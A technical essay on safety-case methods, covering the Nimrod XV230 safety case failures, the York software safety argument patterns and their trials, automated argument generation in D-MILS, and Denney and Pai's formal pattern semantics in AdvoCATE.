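The question about evidence would have exposed the gap most directly. A reviewer who checked whether BAE Systems' reports supported the claim that all hazards were controlled would have found the open and unclassified entries, including H73. This check requires no knowledge of aircraft.

Whether a structural check would have worked depends on how much of the hazard log the argument reproduces. If a single solution represents the whole log, the argument conforms to the pattern and passes the check even if hazards remain open. If the pattern instead requires a separate branch for each hazard, ending in an approved assessment, each open hazard leaves a branch without its evidence. A program can list those branches in seconds, provided the hazard records have been kept. Under the Ministry of Defence's current procedure, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, staff should close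 and mark hazards that no longer apply but not delete them.

Both checks would have caught H73 at the handover in 2004, but not after the project team rated it "Tolerable", because the entry no longer looked unfinished. From then on, a reviewer would have had to ask what the rating was based on.

Checking whether each step is valid reveals a different omission. Controlling every *identified* hazard makes the aircraft safe only if engineers have identified all the important ones. The case missed the danger of the blow-off valve just ahead of the bay. A reviewer could have seen from the wording that the argument needed a claim of completeness, but not that this route for fuel was missing.

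Asking whether the pattern applies would have raised a more general doubt. An argument over hazards can suit an aircraft of any age, but John McDermid and Tim Kelly thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written when an old system was new. Haddon-Cave shared their concerns. For an old system, they wanted engineers to concentrate on finding hazards and deciding where to reduce risk, and to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". This advice might have changed how the team spent its four years, but it would not have led anyone to H73.

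### What a reader could find and what needed the aircraft

The safety case also contained false statements about the Nimrod. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, lists them in its manual. The last column below is a judgement about where a checker could have found each problem.

| What the safety case contained | The actual position | Where to find the problem |
|---|---|---|
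| Many open and unclassified hazards | The work was unfinished | The reports themselves |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither | Design drawings, or a look inside the bay |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight | Aircrew or operating manuals |
| A leak from a fuel coupling would occur once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 alone | Maintenance records |
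| Insulation kept the ducts' surfaces cooler than the air inside | Some sections were bare and some insulation had gaps or was in poor condition | Inspection of the aircraft |
| No mention of the danger from the blow-off valve's position | Spilled fuel could run back and re-enter the fuselage | Incident records, or a study of the whole area |

A reader with only the safety case could have spotted the unfinished hazards but not the other errors. Comparing the case with documents the RAF already had would have revealed several of those, including the leak estimate. Even on the most generous reading, that the estimate applied separately to each of a Nimrod's more than 400 couplings, the fleet would have had to fly about 75,000 hours in a year to produce 30 leaks. That is more than five hours a day, every day of the year, for each of the 38 aircraft that entered service.

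Drawings could not show how the 30-year-old insulation had aged, so somebody had to inspect it. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), in a lesson for its own industry, describes the bay as a "spaghetti junction" of fuel pipes with nine couplings. An inspector could have seen the fuel pipes and the duct side by side, and might have noticed that there was no fire suppression. But the duct is cold on a parked aircraft, so to understand the danger the inspector also needed to hear from aircrew that it stayed hot in flight.

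Engineers use zonal analysis for such problems, considering everything in one part of the aircraft together instead of system by system. An argument organised by system would tend to put the fuel valve and the air duct on different branches. Guidance from AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, makes zonal risk assessment a separate phase and also discusses the Nimrod review.

The false statement about fire suppression did more damage than an omission would have. The Military Aviation Authority observes that an apparently strong safeguard could discourage people from thinking further about the fire. A reviewer looking for missing evidence would have judged this part of the argument complete.

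### Criticisms and recommendations

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases in general had produced "a culture of 'paper safety'". He listed a dozen shortcomings. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, expensive and impenetrable documents, partly to justify their invoices. Other shortcomings help to explain why evidence goes missing. Authors described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring how they had deteriorated. They set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. They rarely involved the people who flew and maintained it. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, very few people knew the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

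Audits did not make up for this, because auditors tended to check how a safety case was produced rather than its content. Haddon-Cave noted that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

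Haddon-Cave also warned about GSN. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. He also worried that an author who starts from the goal "the system is safe" will find a way to reach it. He mistakenly called this goal part of a "fault-tree analysis". A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its possible causes, whereas a GSN argument starts from a favourable claim. The difference rather strengthens his point, since building a fault tree makes engineers think about failure.

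Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case, backed by a single risk register and kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to emphasise that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety.

The MOD accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (*Nimrod Review* statement, Haddon-Cave 2009). The new name proposed for safety cases did not last, if anyone adopted it at all. The Military Aviation Authority's manual still calls the document a safety case and defines it as an argument that an aircraft "is safe for a given application".

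### The people criticised

The review named ten individuals from BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the MOD. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised. It added that the company had already learnt from the mistakes, which the Board of Inquiry had identified in 2007. This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's accusation that the company had deliberately kept the state of the work from its customer. The Defence Secretary also apologised on the day the review was published, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov, and accepted that the MOD had failed in its duty.

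George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that his team and BAE Systems had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. Army Technology reported that he blamed the accident on a "fundamental design flaw", fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe. The aircraft did have this flaw, and the safety case was meant to find such flaws.

Baber also told the review that he had felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed the tier of airworthiness supervision above him. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of reorganisation and a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20%. Haddon-Cave wrote that these pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

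### Was the method at fault?

Haddon-Cave blamed how people had used safety cases and called the method itself "invaluable". The Nimrod case gives this view some support, because BAE Systems' engineers did list the duct fire as a hazard. The failure came when people left it unresolved, concealed how much was unfinished and signed without reading. Kelly also argued in a 2008 article that safety cases need people with the skill to challenge them as well as people who can write them, and that organisations often overlook the challengers.

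Under this defence, good outcomes count in favour of safety cases and bad ones show only that someone did them badly, so no accident could count against the method. The method also has to work for organisations that are short of money and inclined to believe their aircraft is safe, since many of its users will be in that position.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York, are more cautious in *Safety Cases*. They reject the criticism that engineers always write safety cases after development, though this was true of the Nimrod. They accept that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a credible risk. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and that other approaches, such as detailed prescriptive standards for each industry, may be a better use of the effort. For example, a rule against running fuel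 couplings past a hot duct would have applied to the Nimrod however improbable its engineers thought a leak was. But whoever wrote the rule would have had to foresee that combination, and a company would still have needed to check the aircraft against it.

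## Two industrial trials of the York software safety patterns

Filling in a pattern can help engineers find gaps while there is still time to close them. If a pattern calls for a test result for every function, an author can see which functions have none. Researchers at the University of York tried this on the software of a driverless vehicle and of an aircraft system, and reported in 2011 that it had revealed gaps in both.

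They call such a gap an assurance deficit, meaning something unknown or unclear that limits confidence in a safety claim. A deficit is not necessarily a fault, since a component may work perfectly even if nobody has tested it exhaustively.

### What the patterns argue

Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* presents five patterns that link into a single argument about a system's software. Kelly's 1998 collection had offered useful but unconnected pieces of argument, none specifically about software. R. A. Weaver's 2003 York thesis connected its patterns and covered software, but Hawkins and Kelly saw three weaknesses in it. Weaver concentrated on known ways for software to fail and gave too little attention to other aspects of assurance. He dealt with tracing safety requirements at one point in the argument, although engineers build up that assurance gradually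 as they refine the design. His patterns were also too rigid for new technologies.

The York patterns follow the software through successive levels of design, called tiers. One project might have tiers for the architecture, high-level design, low-level design and source code, while another might have fewer.

- The **high-level pattern** starts from the claim that the software is acceptably safe to operate within its system. It argues over each hazard to which the software may contribute, and then over each way in which it may contribute.
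- The **software contribution pattern** takes one of those contributions and argues over the safety requirements at one tier. For each requirement, the author gives evidence at that tier, carries the requirement down to the next tier, or does both.
- The **requirements identification pattern** supports the claim that the requirements at each tier properly capture those of the tier above.
- The **hazardous contribution pattern** supports the claim that the engineers have dealt with any new dangerous failures that the design at that tier could introduce.
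- The **grouping pattern** is a version of the software contribution pattern that divides a large argument into manageable parts.

An author who uses the full set of patterns has to show at every tier that the software meets its safety requirements, that those requirements suit the tier and trace back to those of the tier above, that the design contains no hazardous errors, and that someone has worked out what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

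The catalogue makes the claims about capturing requirements and about new dangerous failures optional at each tier, and an author may replace either with an assumption. Hawkins and Kelly warn that doing so significantly reduces assurance, and they refer authors to an "Argument justification" pattern for defending the choice, but the catalogue does not contain that pattern. The notes on hazardous contributions also tell authors to support three goals that do not appear in the diagram and may be left over from an earlier version. A structural check against the diagrams would therefore accept an argument that had dropped important claims without explanation.

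### A driverless vehicle that loses its GPS signal

*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues) sets four criteria for the trials. The patterns should be easy for development teams to apply and flexible enough for any safety-critical software. The resulting argument should focus on how the software contributes to hazards, and readers should be able to judge easily whether it is sufficient. Revealing assurance deficits is not one of the four criteria, although the abstract includes it and the conclusion treats it as the most important result.

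The vehicle was the Wildcat, a prototype that BAE Systems adapted from an all-terrain vehicle. It follows a route of GPS positions and avoids stationary objects. If it loses the GPS signal, it estimates its position from sensors, including an inertial measurement unit that detects the vehicle's motion. The error in this estimate can keep growing, so in a long tunnel the vehicle could hit something its planned path avoids.

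Researchers who had never used the patterns and had limited experience of safety cases filled them in for one part of the collision hazard. They began with an existing safety requirement that the vehicle should keep to its last good path until the GPS signal returned. The high-level pattern has blanks for a hazard and for the software's contribution to it, but this requirement supplied neither. It also did not specify whether hardware or software should keep the vehicle on its path.

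The deficit was that nobody had clearly identified how the software could cause a collision. The researchers rewrote the requirement as a hazard (a collision with a stationary object) and a contribution (the software's failure to plan a safe path without GPS).

They then divided the requirement into more detailed ones for the software. During a momentary loss of signal, the software should plan new paths using the inertial unit. If the loss lasts more than 30 seconds, it should stop the vehicle. Neither quite matches the original requirement, because a new path is not the last good path and a stopped vehicle is not following a path. Hawkins and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch, but the requirements identification pattern should lead a reviewer to it, since the pattern includes a claim that the detailed requirements adequately capture the original.

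The researchers also stopped at the point where they would normally have presented evidence. The Wildcat trial therefore shows that the patterns can expose an unclear hazard analysis, but not whether they expose missing test results.

### An aircraft system with a safety monitor

The aircraft trial did get as far as evidence, although the software was still at an early stage and much of the evidence was only planned. The paper does not name the system or identify who filled in the patterns.

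The software has two main parts. The Controller does the system's work, but it has to send every critical output as a request to the Safety Monitor. The Safety Monitor receives the same external inputs and blocks any output that would break a safety property. Engineers had derived these properties from the system's hazards and written them in Z, a mathematical specification language.

The York patterns call for direct evidence at every tier that the software satisfies the safety properties. Only one of the project's four kinds of evidence provided it:

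| Design tier | Evidence | What the evidence compares the software with |
|---|---|---|
| Whole software system | System tests | The safety properties |
| Architecture | Module tests | The specification of each module |
| Class design | Unit tests | The design specification |
| Source code | Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Proof annotations that engineers wrote into the code |

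The other three kinds are useful only if the documents or annotations they rely on capture the safety properties correctly. Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on the class design, which divides the Safety Monitor into smaller units of code. No evidence directly showed that these classes respected the properties.

For example, suppose one safety property of the level crossing is that the barriers stay down until the train has passed. A designer turns this into a class that keeps them down for 60 seconds, and unit tests confirm that it does. If a slow train takes 90 seconds, the barriers rise before it has passed, even though the software met its tests.

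As with the crossing's test plan, a structural check would be unlikely to find this deficit. The trial's solution was to restate the safety properties explicitly at each tier so that engineers could test against them.

The trial also showed that the project had looked for new ways the software could fail only at the architecture tier, and in a fairly unstructured way. Later design steps can introduce dangerous behaviour too. The development team commented that much of its effort went into general assurance activities rather than addressing the software's specific contributions to hazards.

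### How strong is this evidence?

The trials show that people using the patterns can find real, specific deficits in time to act on them. Two examples are enough to support a claim this modest.

The trials don't show that the patterns find more deficits than other methods would. No second team reviewed the same software without the patterns, and an experienced engineer might have noticed the weakness in the unit tests anyway. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that, without the patterns, people "may well not" have discovered the aircraft deficits until later, but they had no way to check. They also didn't report the total number of deficits found or any later search for ones the patterns had missed.

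All four of the paper's authors worked at York, and two of them, Hawkins and Kelly, had written the catalogue. The newcomers on the Wildcat trial provide a little independence, but the paper presents their work as the authors' own. The paper concludes that the patterns are fairly easy to understand, but it acknowledges that unfamiliar users had difficulties and that people applying them need clearer instructions.

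Two later publications state the result more firmly without adding new evidence. A version of the catalogue that cites the 2011 paper describes the patterns' effectiveness as "demonstrated". Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation*, cite the same paper as showing that patterns help developers. A fairer test would give some teams the patterns and others only general guidance, and have independent reviewers count the deficits that each team found and missed.

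The high-level pattern deliberately assumes that engineers have correctly identified all system hazards, because that work belongs to the wider system and not to its software. A software team could therefore fill in every pattern carefully and still have no reason to look for a missing hazard, such as the Nimrod's badly placed blow-off valve.

### Filling in a pattern from a design model

The researchers in the 2011 trials filled in the patterns by hand. By 2015 the York group had a program that could do much of this automatically. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues describe it in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*. The program reads the engineers' own models of the system, whereas some other tools use a table of data prepared in advance.

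The York group calls each blank in a pattern a role. A *weaving model* links each role to a kind of element in the system's models, such as a component or a requirement. It also records how the models relate to one another, because one model rarely contains everything. For example, a design model may list the components but not how engineers verified them. Since the links are to *kinds* of element, engineers can usually change the design and rerun the program without changing the weaving model.

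The group's example is a small cryptographic controller, which takes readable messages from a "red" network, encrypts their content and sends them on a "black" network. The headers must stay readable so that the black network can route each message. A component called crypto encrypts the content, and one called bypass carries the headers around crypto. The security policy is that no unencrypted content may reach the black network. Hawkins, Kelly and Habli explain in *Developing Assurance Cases for D-MILS Systems* that the policy depends only on crypto and bypass. The other two components, also called red and black, can be completely untrusted.

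The role "trusted software component" becomes a finished claim in four steps:

1. The program finds the goal "{trusted software component X} enforces its local policy" in the pattern, with a symbol showing that it repeats for each trusted component.
2. It looks up the role in the weaving model to see which kind of element it needs.
3. It searches the design model for elements of that kind and finds crypto and bypass.
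4. It creates the goals "crypto enforces its local policy" and "bypass enforces its local policy", and connects them to the argument.

Engineers still have to support both claims. For bypass, they need evidence that it lets through only valid headers.

### When the model has a gap

If the program has no model to fill a role from, it leaves the role blank for a person to complete. A missing link in the weaving model can produce an error message. Both help people find the unfinished parts of the argument.

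It is less clear what happens when the link exists but the model contains no matching element. Hawkins and colleagues write that the program flags incomplete information. But in their simplified outline of the code, it creates a goal only when it finds a match, so the goal would just not appear if there were no matches. The full program may handle this better. A structural check could also catch the missing goal if it follows SCSC in requiring at least one copy of a repeated goal.

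A partly complete model is more dangerous. *D4.3 Integration of formal evidence and expression in MILS assurance case* (2015), from the European D-MILS project on high-assurance distributed systems, defines a trusted component as one for which engineers have specified a formal requirement. Suppose the controller's engineers forgot to write a requirement for bypass. The program would find one trusted component, crypto, and create one goal. The argument would then treat bypass as needing no assurance, even though it could leak whole messages disguised as headers. The argument would still match the model, as with the crossing's outdated list of functions.

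D-MILS has another safeguard that might catch this mistake. Engineers formally verify that the components' requirements together guarantee the properties required of the whole system. Without a requirement on bypass, the proof that no unencrypted content reaches the black network should fail.

No such proof checks that the list of system properties is complete. If nobody wrote down that the timing of messages must not reveal anything secret, no failed proof would reveal the omission. In the pattern that Hawkins and colleagues published, the list's completeness was a claim to be supported elsewhere, because it was outside the project's scope. In the project's October 2015 report, that claim had become an assumption.

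### What the program produced

The D-MILS Project published the program's output for Starlight, a small example system that handles a user's commands at two levels of security. Commands sent in high-security mode must not be visible to the low-security component. The program correctly created a claim for each of the four trusted components, but it left the context element that should have listed them blank and attached an error message. A reviewer could see the omission, but would need to fill in the list before comparing it with the claims.

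A more serious problem produced no error message. The Starlight model contained three formal properties, one of which expressed the security requirement. The engineers had put the formulas for the other two in the field that the program reads, but for the security property that field contained only the word "any", and the formula was in a different field. The program therefore generated the claim "any is satisfied in the MILS-AADL system model" (MILS-AADL is the project's design language).

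The claim stating the example's most important property had become meaningless, but it was in the right place with the right connections, and the project's report lists it without comment among the claims that need support. A moderately careful reader would probably ask what "any" meant. An omission such as the missing bypass requirement would be harder to notice, because it leaves no strange wording.

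Starlight was a small demonstration of a prototype, and the project had not yet built its planned checks of the finished argument against the system models. But the example counts against the statement by Hawkins and colleagues that automation eliminates human error in filling in patterns. Automation eliminates copying errors, but it also copies any errors in the models into the argument. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that the method also depends on a correct weaving model. The cryptographic controller paper claims only that automation reduces human error, and it keeps human review as a key part of the method.

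### Questioning the source documents

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) deals more directly with gaps in the source documents. After writing each level of the argument, Hawkins asks developers to look for significant reasons why it might be wrong and to respond to each one before continuing. Independent reviewers also look for reasons the developers missed.

His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. An argument with one claim for each hazard would match the log perfectly. The developers then question whether the log is complete. Experience with earlier pumps shows that it isn't, because some patients are allergic to the materials. The developers add this hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. They also argue that their process for finding hazards was thorough, and arrange for users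 to report new hazards once the pump is in service.

Another challenge is that the design document may not match the pump as manufactured. Hawkins answers it with an argument about the engineers' qualifications, the reviews of the document and how the company manages it. This evidence is all indirect. A company with qualified staff and good procedures could still have an outdated drawing. Comparing a finished pump with the document would test the match directly.

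Hawkins has so far illustrated the method only with this simplified pump. He leaves more complex examples, and trials by independent developers, to future work.

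## An unmanned aircraft argument generated from a formal pattern

Checking that an argument follows its pattern correctly requires an exact definition of which arguments the pattern allows. In *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (2013), Denney and Pai published such a definition and an algorithm that fills in a pattern from a table of data. They worked as contractors at NASA's Ames Research Center, and their main example was based on a safety case for an unmanned aircraft. Their 2015 NASA report extended the theory and described how they had built it into AdvoCATE, the Assurance Case Automation Toolset.

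### Arguments and patterns as graphs

Denney and Pai treat an argument as a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node has some text and one of the six GSN types (they call a solution "evidence"). The arrows may not form a loop, and four rules restrict them further:

1. Every root, meaning a node that no arrow enters, is a goal.
2. Arrows leave only goals and strategies.
3. No arrow leads from a goal to another goal.
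4. No arrow leads from a strategy to another strategy or to evidence.

The ban on goal-to-goal arrows is stricter than the SCSC standard and makes authors explain why the lower goals support the upper one. Denney and Pai accept that engineers often ignore the ban, and AdvoCATE supports both conventions. None of the four rules requires a branch to end in evidence, and a diagram consisting of the single goal "The aircraft is safe" satisfies them all.

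A pattern is a graph of the same kind with some extra labels:

- A node with a blank has a **parameter**, which has a name and a type, such as "requirement". Denney and Pai call these data nodes, and call nodes without a blank boilerplate.
- A **range on repetition**, *L*..*H*, gives the smallest and largest number of copies of a node. An optional node has the range 0..1.
- A **range on choice** gives the number of alternatives that the author must take, such as one to three of three strategies.

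A pattern, unlike a finished argument, may contain loops. A goal about one requirement can lead to goals about more detailed requirements, and the same part of the pattern then applies to each of those goals.

Some graphs of this kind make no sense as patterns, so Denney and Pai add two conditions. The **multiplicity condition** concerns copying. Suppose a pattern let the author repeat the goal "Testing is complete", which has no blank. A program would have no reason to make three copies instead of thirty, and all the copies would be identical. A repeatable boilerplate node must therefore lead to a data node, whose values determine the number of copies, with no other repeatable boilerplate on the way. Writing *b* ↠ *c* when a chain of arrows leads from *b* to *c*, the condition for every node *b* is:

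multi(*b*) and not data(*b*) ⇒ there is a *c* with *b* ↠ *c* and data(*c*), and no node *x* after *b* on the way to *c* has both multi(*x*) and not data(*x*).

**Well-foundedness** rules out loops with no exit. If the only way to support a requirement were to break it down into further requirements, the argument could never finish. Write *a* ⇢ *B* when every sufficiently long path from node *a* passes through some node in the set *B*. A pattern is well-founded if it contains no node *a* and set *B*, with *a* outside *B*, such that

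*a* ⇢ *B*, and *b* ⇢ {*a*} for every *b* in *B*.

In such a trap, every path from *a* would reach *B* and every path from *B* would return to *a*.

### Which arguments a pattern allows

An author turns a pattern into an argument by removing its open decisions. Denney and Pai call this refinement and define four kinds of step, most of which the level crossing can illustrate:

- **Fill a parameter.** "{Function Y} is safe" becomes "Road warning is safe".
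- **Resolve a choice.** The author keeps the goal about harmless interactions and drops the one about independence.
- **Resolve a repetition.** The function goal becomes three separate goals, provided that three is within the range.
- **Unfold a loop.** A fresh copy of the part that the loop leads back to replaces the backward arrow.

They write *P* ⊑ *C* when some sequence of these steps leads from pattern *P* to *C*. The meaning of a pattern is then the set of all arguments that it can become:

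⟦*P*⟧ = {*A* | *P* ⊑ *C* and *E*(*A*) = *C*}

*E*(*A*) rewrites the argument *A* as a pattern with no blanks and with all ranges 1..1, so that both sides of the equation are the same kind of object.

An argument instantiates the pattern *P* correctly if and only if it belongs to ⟦*P*⟧. The crossing argument without an interaction claim does not belong, because no refinement step lets the author drop both alternatives of a "1 of 2" choice.

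Whether an existing argument is an instance of a pattern has a definite answer, but in 2015 Denney and Pai still listed an algorithm for checking this as future work. AdvoCATE instead generated arguments that should be instances by construction, an assurance that is lost if an engineer later edits one by hand. For each generated node that had a blank, AdvoCATE does record the pattern node and the value it came from, which a future checker could use.

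### Six rows of data

The requirements breakdown pattern came from the work on the Swift unmanned aircraft. It turns a requirements table into an argument. The top goal is that a requirement holds, and its contexts give the requirement's source and the part of the system it applies to. The author supports this goal in at least one of three ways: by arguing over lower-level requirements, by arguing over requirements allocated to parts of the system, or by using a verification method such as testing. The author can support the goals for lower-level and allocated requirements in the same three ways. A verification method leads to an "evidence assertion", a goal that states exactly what the evidence shows, and then to the verification result.

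Denney and Pai published a table of dummy data for this pattern. In the version below, "attach to" gives the existing node from which a row continues, which they call the join point.

| Row | Attach to | Lower-level requirements | Allocated requirement | Verification methods | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start with R1, source S, allocation A) | R1.1, R1.2 | AR1 | VM11, VM12 | VA11, VA12 |
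| 2 | VM12 | | | | VA22 |
| 3 | R1.1 | | | VM1.11, VM1.12 | VA1.11, VA1.12 |
| 4 | R1.2 | R1.2.1, R1.2.2 | AR1.2 | | |
| 5 | R1.2.1 | | | VM1.2.1 | VA1.2.1 |
| 6 | AR1.2 | | AR1.2.1 | VM1.2 | VA1.2 |

The algorithm processes the rows in order, working through each row column by column. For each value, it creates a node and any boilerplate that the pattern places between that node and the one above.

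1. The program creates the goal that R1 holds and attaches its two contexts. It adds the strategy "Argument over lower-level requirements" once, with goals for R1.1 and R1.2 beneath it, and a strategy for allocated requirements with a goal for AR1. VM11 and VM12 each get a strategy of their own. Under VM11 the program places one evidence assertion, supported by VA11 and VA12.
2. VM12 already exists, so the program adds an evidence assertion and VA22 beneath it. The assertion is boilerplate, but it comes after a repeatable node, so each method with a result gets its own copy.
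3. R1.1 gets strategies for VM1.11 and VM1.12. Both results in the row belong to VM1.11.
4. R1.2 breaks down further, which unfolds the loop once. The program adds goals for R1.2.1, R1.2.2 and AR1.2, with the strategies that lead to them.
5. R1.2.1 gets a method, an evidence assertion and a result.
6. AR1.2 gets a further allocated requirement, and the program adds the method VM1.2 with its assertion and result.

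*Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2018) includes the argument that AdvoCATE generated from this data. The argument has 33 nodes: 13 goals, 11 strategies, 7 results and 2 contexts.

The argument also has gaps. No row attaches anything to R1.2.2, so that requirement appears in the argument as a claim without support. VM1.12 is a verification method with no result. AR1 and AR1.2.1 may also lack support, depending on which goals the methods in rows 1 and 6 belong to. The data are invented, so the gaps are not evidence about the Swift, but they show that AdvoCATE will draw an incomplete argument from an incomplete table.

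### When the algorithm is correct

Denney and Pai do not promise a correct instance for every table. The 2013 paper says that a table τ complies with a pattern *P*, written τ ⊨ *P*, if it meets two conditions:

- **Cardinality:** the number of values for each node falls within the pattern's range on repetition.
- **Upwards closure:** if a row fills a node, it also fills the data nodes between that node and the row's join point.

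The paper then states a correctness property, without proof. If *P* is well-founded and satisfies the multiplicity condition, and τ ⊨ *P*, then

instantiate(*P*, τ) ∈ ⟦*P*⟧.

This was too strong, because the cardinality condition covers ranges on repetition but not on choice. A goal such as R1.2.2, which uses none of its three possible strategies, could therefore pass the check even though the pattern requires at least one.

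The 2015 report corrects the statement and sketches a proof. It adds a condition that no node in an instance may have two parents. It also weakens the conclusion, so that a compliant table yields a *sub-argument*, the upper part of some complete instance. Only a "full" table is guaranteed to yield a complete instance. A compliant table is full if it is also closed downwards, meaning that wherever it fills a node, it supplies enough values for the nodes below to satisfy the ranges on both choice and repetition.

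### Deleting a test result

Deleting VA1.2.1 from row 5 would leave the argument with no evidence for R1.2.1, because VA1.2.1 is the only result for the only method that verifies that requirement.

Upwards closure does not detect a method that has no result, so it does not reject the table. Nothing lies below a result in the pattern, so deleting one cannot leave another value without a parent. The condition would reject a row that kept the result VA1.2.1 but had lost the method VM1.2.1, because the result would then have no parent.

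Cardinality looks more promising. In the 2018 version of the pattern, every method needs at least one result, and VM1.2.1 now has none. But the published formula leaves some doubt about what to count:

- If the minimum applies to each row, the deletion fails the test. So does the original table, because row 4 contains no results and was never meant to.
- If the minimum applies to the whole column, the deletion passes, because six of the seven results remain.
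- If the minimum applies to each method, the deletion fails, as it should. But the original table fails too, because VM1.12 has no result.

Counting by method is the sensible reading. Since AdvoCATE generated an argument from the original table anyway, it apparently did not enforce that reading.

The 2015 requirement for a full table identifies the deletion, because a filled method now has too few results below it. However, a partial table is still acceptable input. Neither published version of the algorithm tests for fullness before it runs, and the original table was not full either. Anyone using this definition as a check would have to run it separately and treat a partial table as an error.

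The generated diagram gives little warning. Denney and Pai made it a rule that nodes without values do not appear in the instance. The algorithm creates an evidence assertion only on its way to a result, so when VA1.2.1 goes, the assertion above it goes as well. The branch simply stops at "Argument by verification method VM1.2.1". How visible a gap is depends on how much of the table is missing:

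| Missing from the table | What the diagram shows | Would a minimum of one per parent reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| VA1.11, one of two results for VM1.11 | A branch that looks complete | No, because one result remains |
| VA1.2.1, the only result for its method | A branch that ends in a strategy | Yes |
| VM1.2.1 and its result | A branch that ends in a goal | Yes, through the range on choice |
| R1.2.1 and everything below it | No branch at all | No, because R1.2.2 remains |

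Two of the omissions, including the largest, leave no trace, as with the crossing's outdated list of functions. Denney and Pai mention an alternative design in which the program would keep the empty nodes and mark them as unfinished, leaving a visible placeholder where VA1.2.1 should be. This would not restore R1.2.1, because the program cannot detect a missing node that has no entry in the table.

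### A minimum of zero

The result of the check also depends on the lower bound that the pattern's author sets for the number of results. If that bound is zero, resolving the repetition can mean making no copies, so an argument with a verification method and no result belongs to ⟦*P*⟧. Deleting VA1.2.1 would then break no condition, and that part of the table would still count as full. The instance would conform to the pattern while citing no evidence for R1.2.1.

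Under Denney and Pai's reading of the solid ball, an author who forgets to label one could create such a range by accident. AdvoCATE treats a range of 0..0 as an error but accepts zero as a lower bound, which authors sometimes need. The Swift's hazard pattern, for example, has a link with the range 0..*h*. A reviewer should therefore check, for every zero in a pattern, whether an argument with nothing in that place could still establish its conclusion. This takes only a few minutes because a pattern is usually much smaller than the arguments engineers generate from it.

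### A conforming argument can cite the wrong thing

If the table is full and the pattern is suitable, conformance guarantees that the argument has a shape the pattern allows, with no loops or open choices, the number of branches within range, and each value under the right kind of parent. A person copying hundreds of requirements by hand could easily get some of this wrong. Denney and Pai's colleagues at Ames used the method to build an argument with well over two thousand nodes from more than five hundred requirements for a model of a twin-engine aircraft.

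Refinement does not check whether a cited test is adequate, because none of its steps depends on what the test found. A parameter accepts any value of its type, and in the 2018 patterns nearly every type is "string", meaning any text. VA1.2.1 could name a thorough test report, a failed test or a document that does not exist, and the generated argument would have the same structure. The meaningless claim that "any is satisfied" in the Starlight example would also have passed.

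The paper's Swift example contains a small error of this sort. An excerpt from the aircraft's hazard table lists requirement RF.166, that all fasteners must have locking mechanisms. The pattern's data table lists it as RG.166, so the generated argument contains the claim that "RG.166" holds. The misprint is harmless in an illustration, but in a working safety case the argument would cite a wrong or nonexistent requirement while still conforming to the pattern.

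The same excerpt lists a switch that sticks open, with no mitigation beside it. AdvoCATE turned this entry into the goal that the failure "is managed", with nothing underneath to support it. The full hazard table may contain a mitigation, but the pattern supplies the goal's wording, so AdvoCATE will write "is managed" whether or not anybody has managed the failure.

The results column is also suspect, because an engineer can fill in an expected result before anyone has run the test. Denney and Pai head the column "Verification Allocation", and in 2018 they described the Swift's requirements table as containing "the expected verification results". AdvoCATE would place an expected result in a node labelled "Verification result". The crossing argument has a similar error, with a test plan where a test report belonged.

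The evidence assertion is the natural place to expose this, but the program cannot fill it in from the table because its wording depends on the claim above it and on the method. In the printed instance, all five assertions still contain the placeholder "Evidence Assertion". An engineer has to write them, and a reviewer has to compare each one with the document it describes. The generated argument is therefore least complete where a reader would judge whether the tests are good enough.

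### Later checks and queries

By 2018, AdvoCATE also checked the finished argument. Each time a user saves a diagram, the tool checks it for loops, duplicate identifiers, multiple roots, nodes with more than one parent, goals joined directly to goals, and pattern nodes whose blanks lack a proper parameter. Users choose whether each problem counts as an error, a warning or neither. These checks cover the general form of a diagram, not its match with a particular pattern, and they don't detect a branch that stops at a strategy.

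The query and verification tools are more useful for finding missing evidence. Users can label nodes and then ask for a view of only the relevant parts. Denney and Pai demonstrated this on a part of the Swift safety case that deals with the aircraft unexpectedly pitching nose-down during descent and landing, which could destroy the aircraft and damage the runway. They asked for every goal connected with a regulation and everything beneath it. AdvoCATE returned two unfinished branches, one about the rate of descent and the other about approach speed.

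They then tested whether every goal in that part of the case eventually led to evidence. Some did not, and AdvoCATE listed them. The same test would detect the deleted result in the requirements example, because R1.2.1 would no longer lead to any evidence. It would also flag R1.2.2. The test does not use the pattern or the data table.

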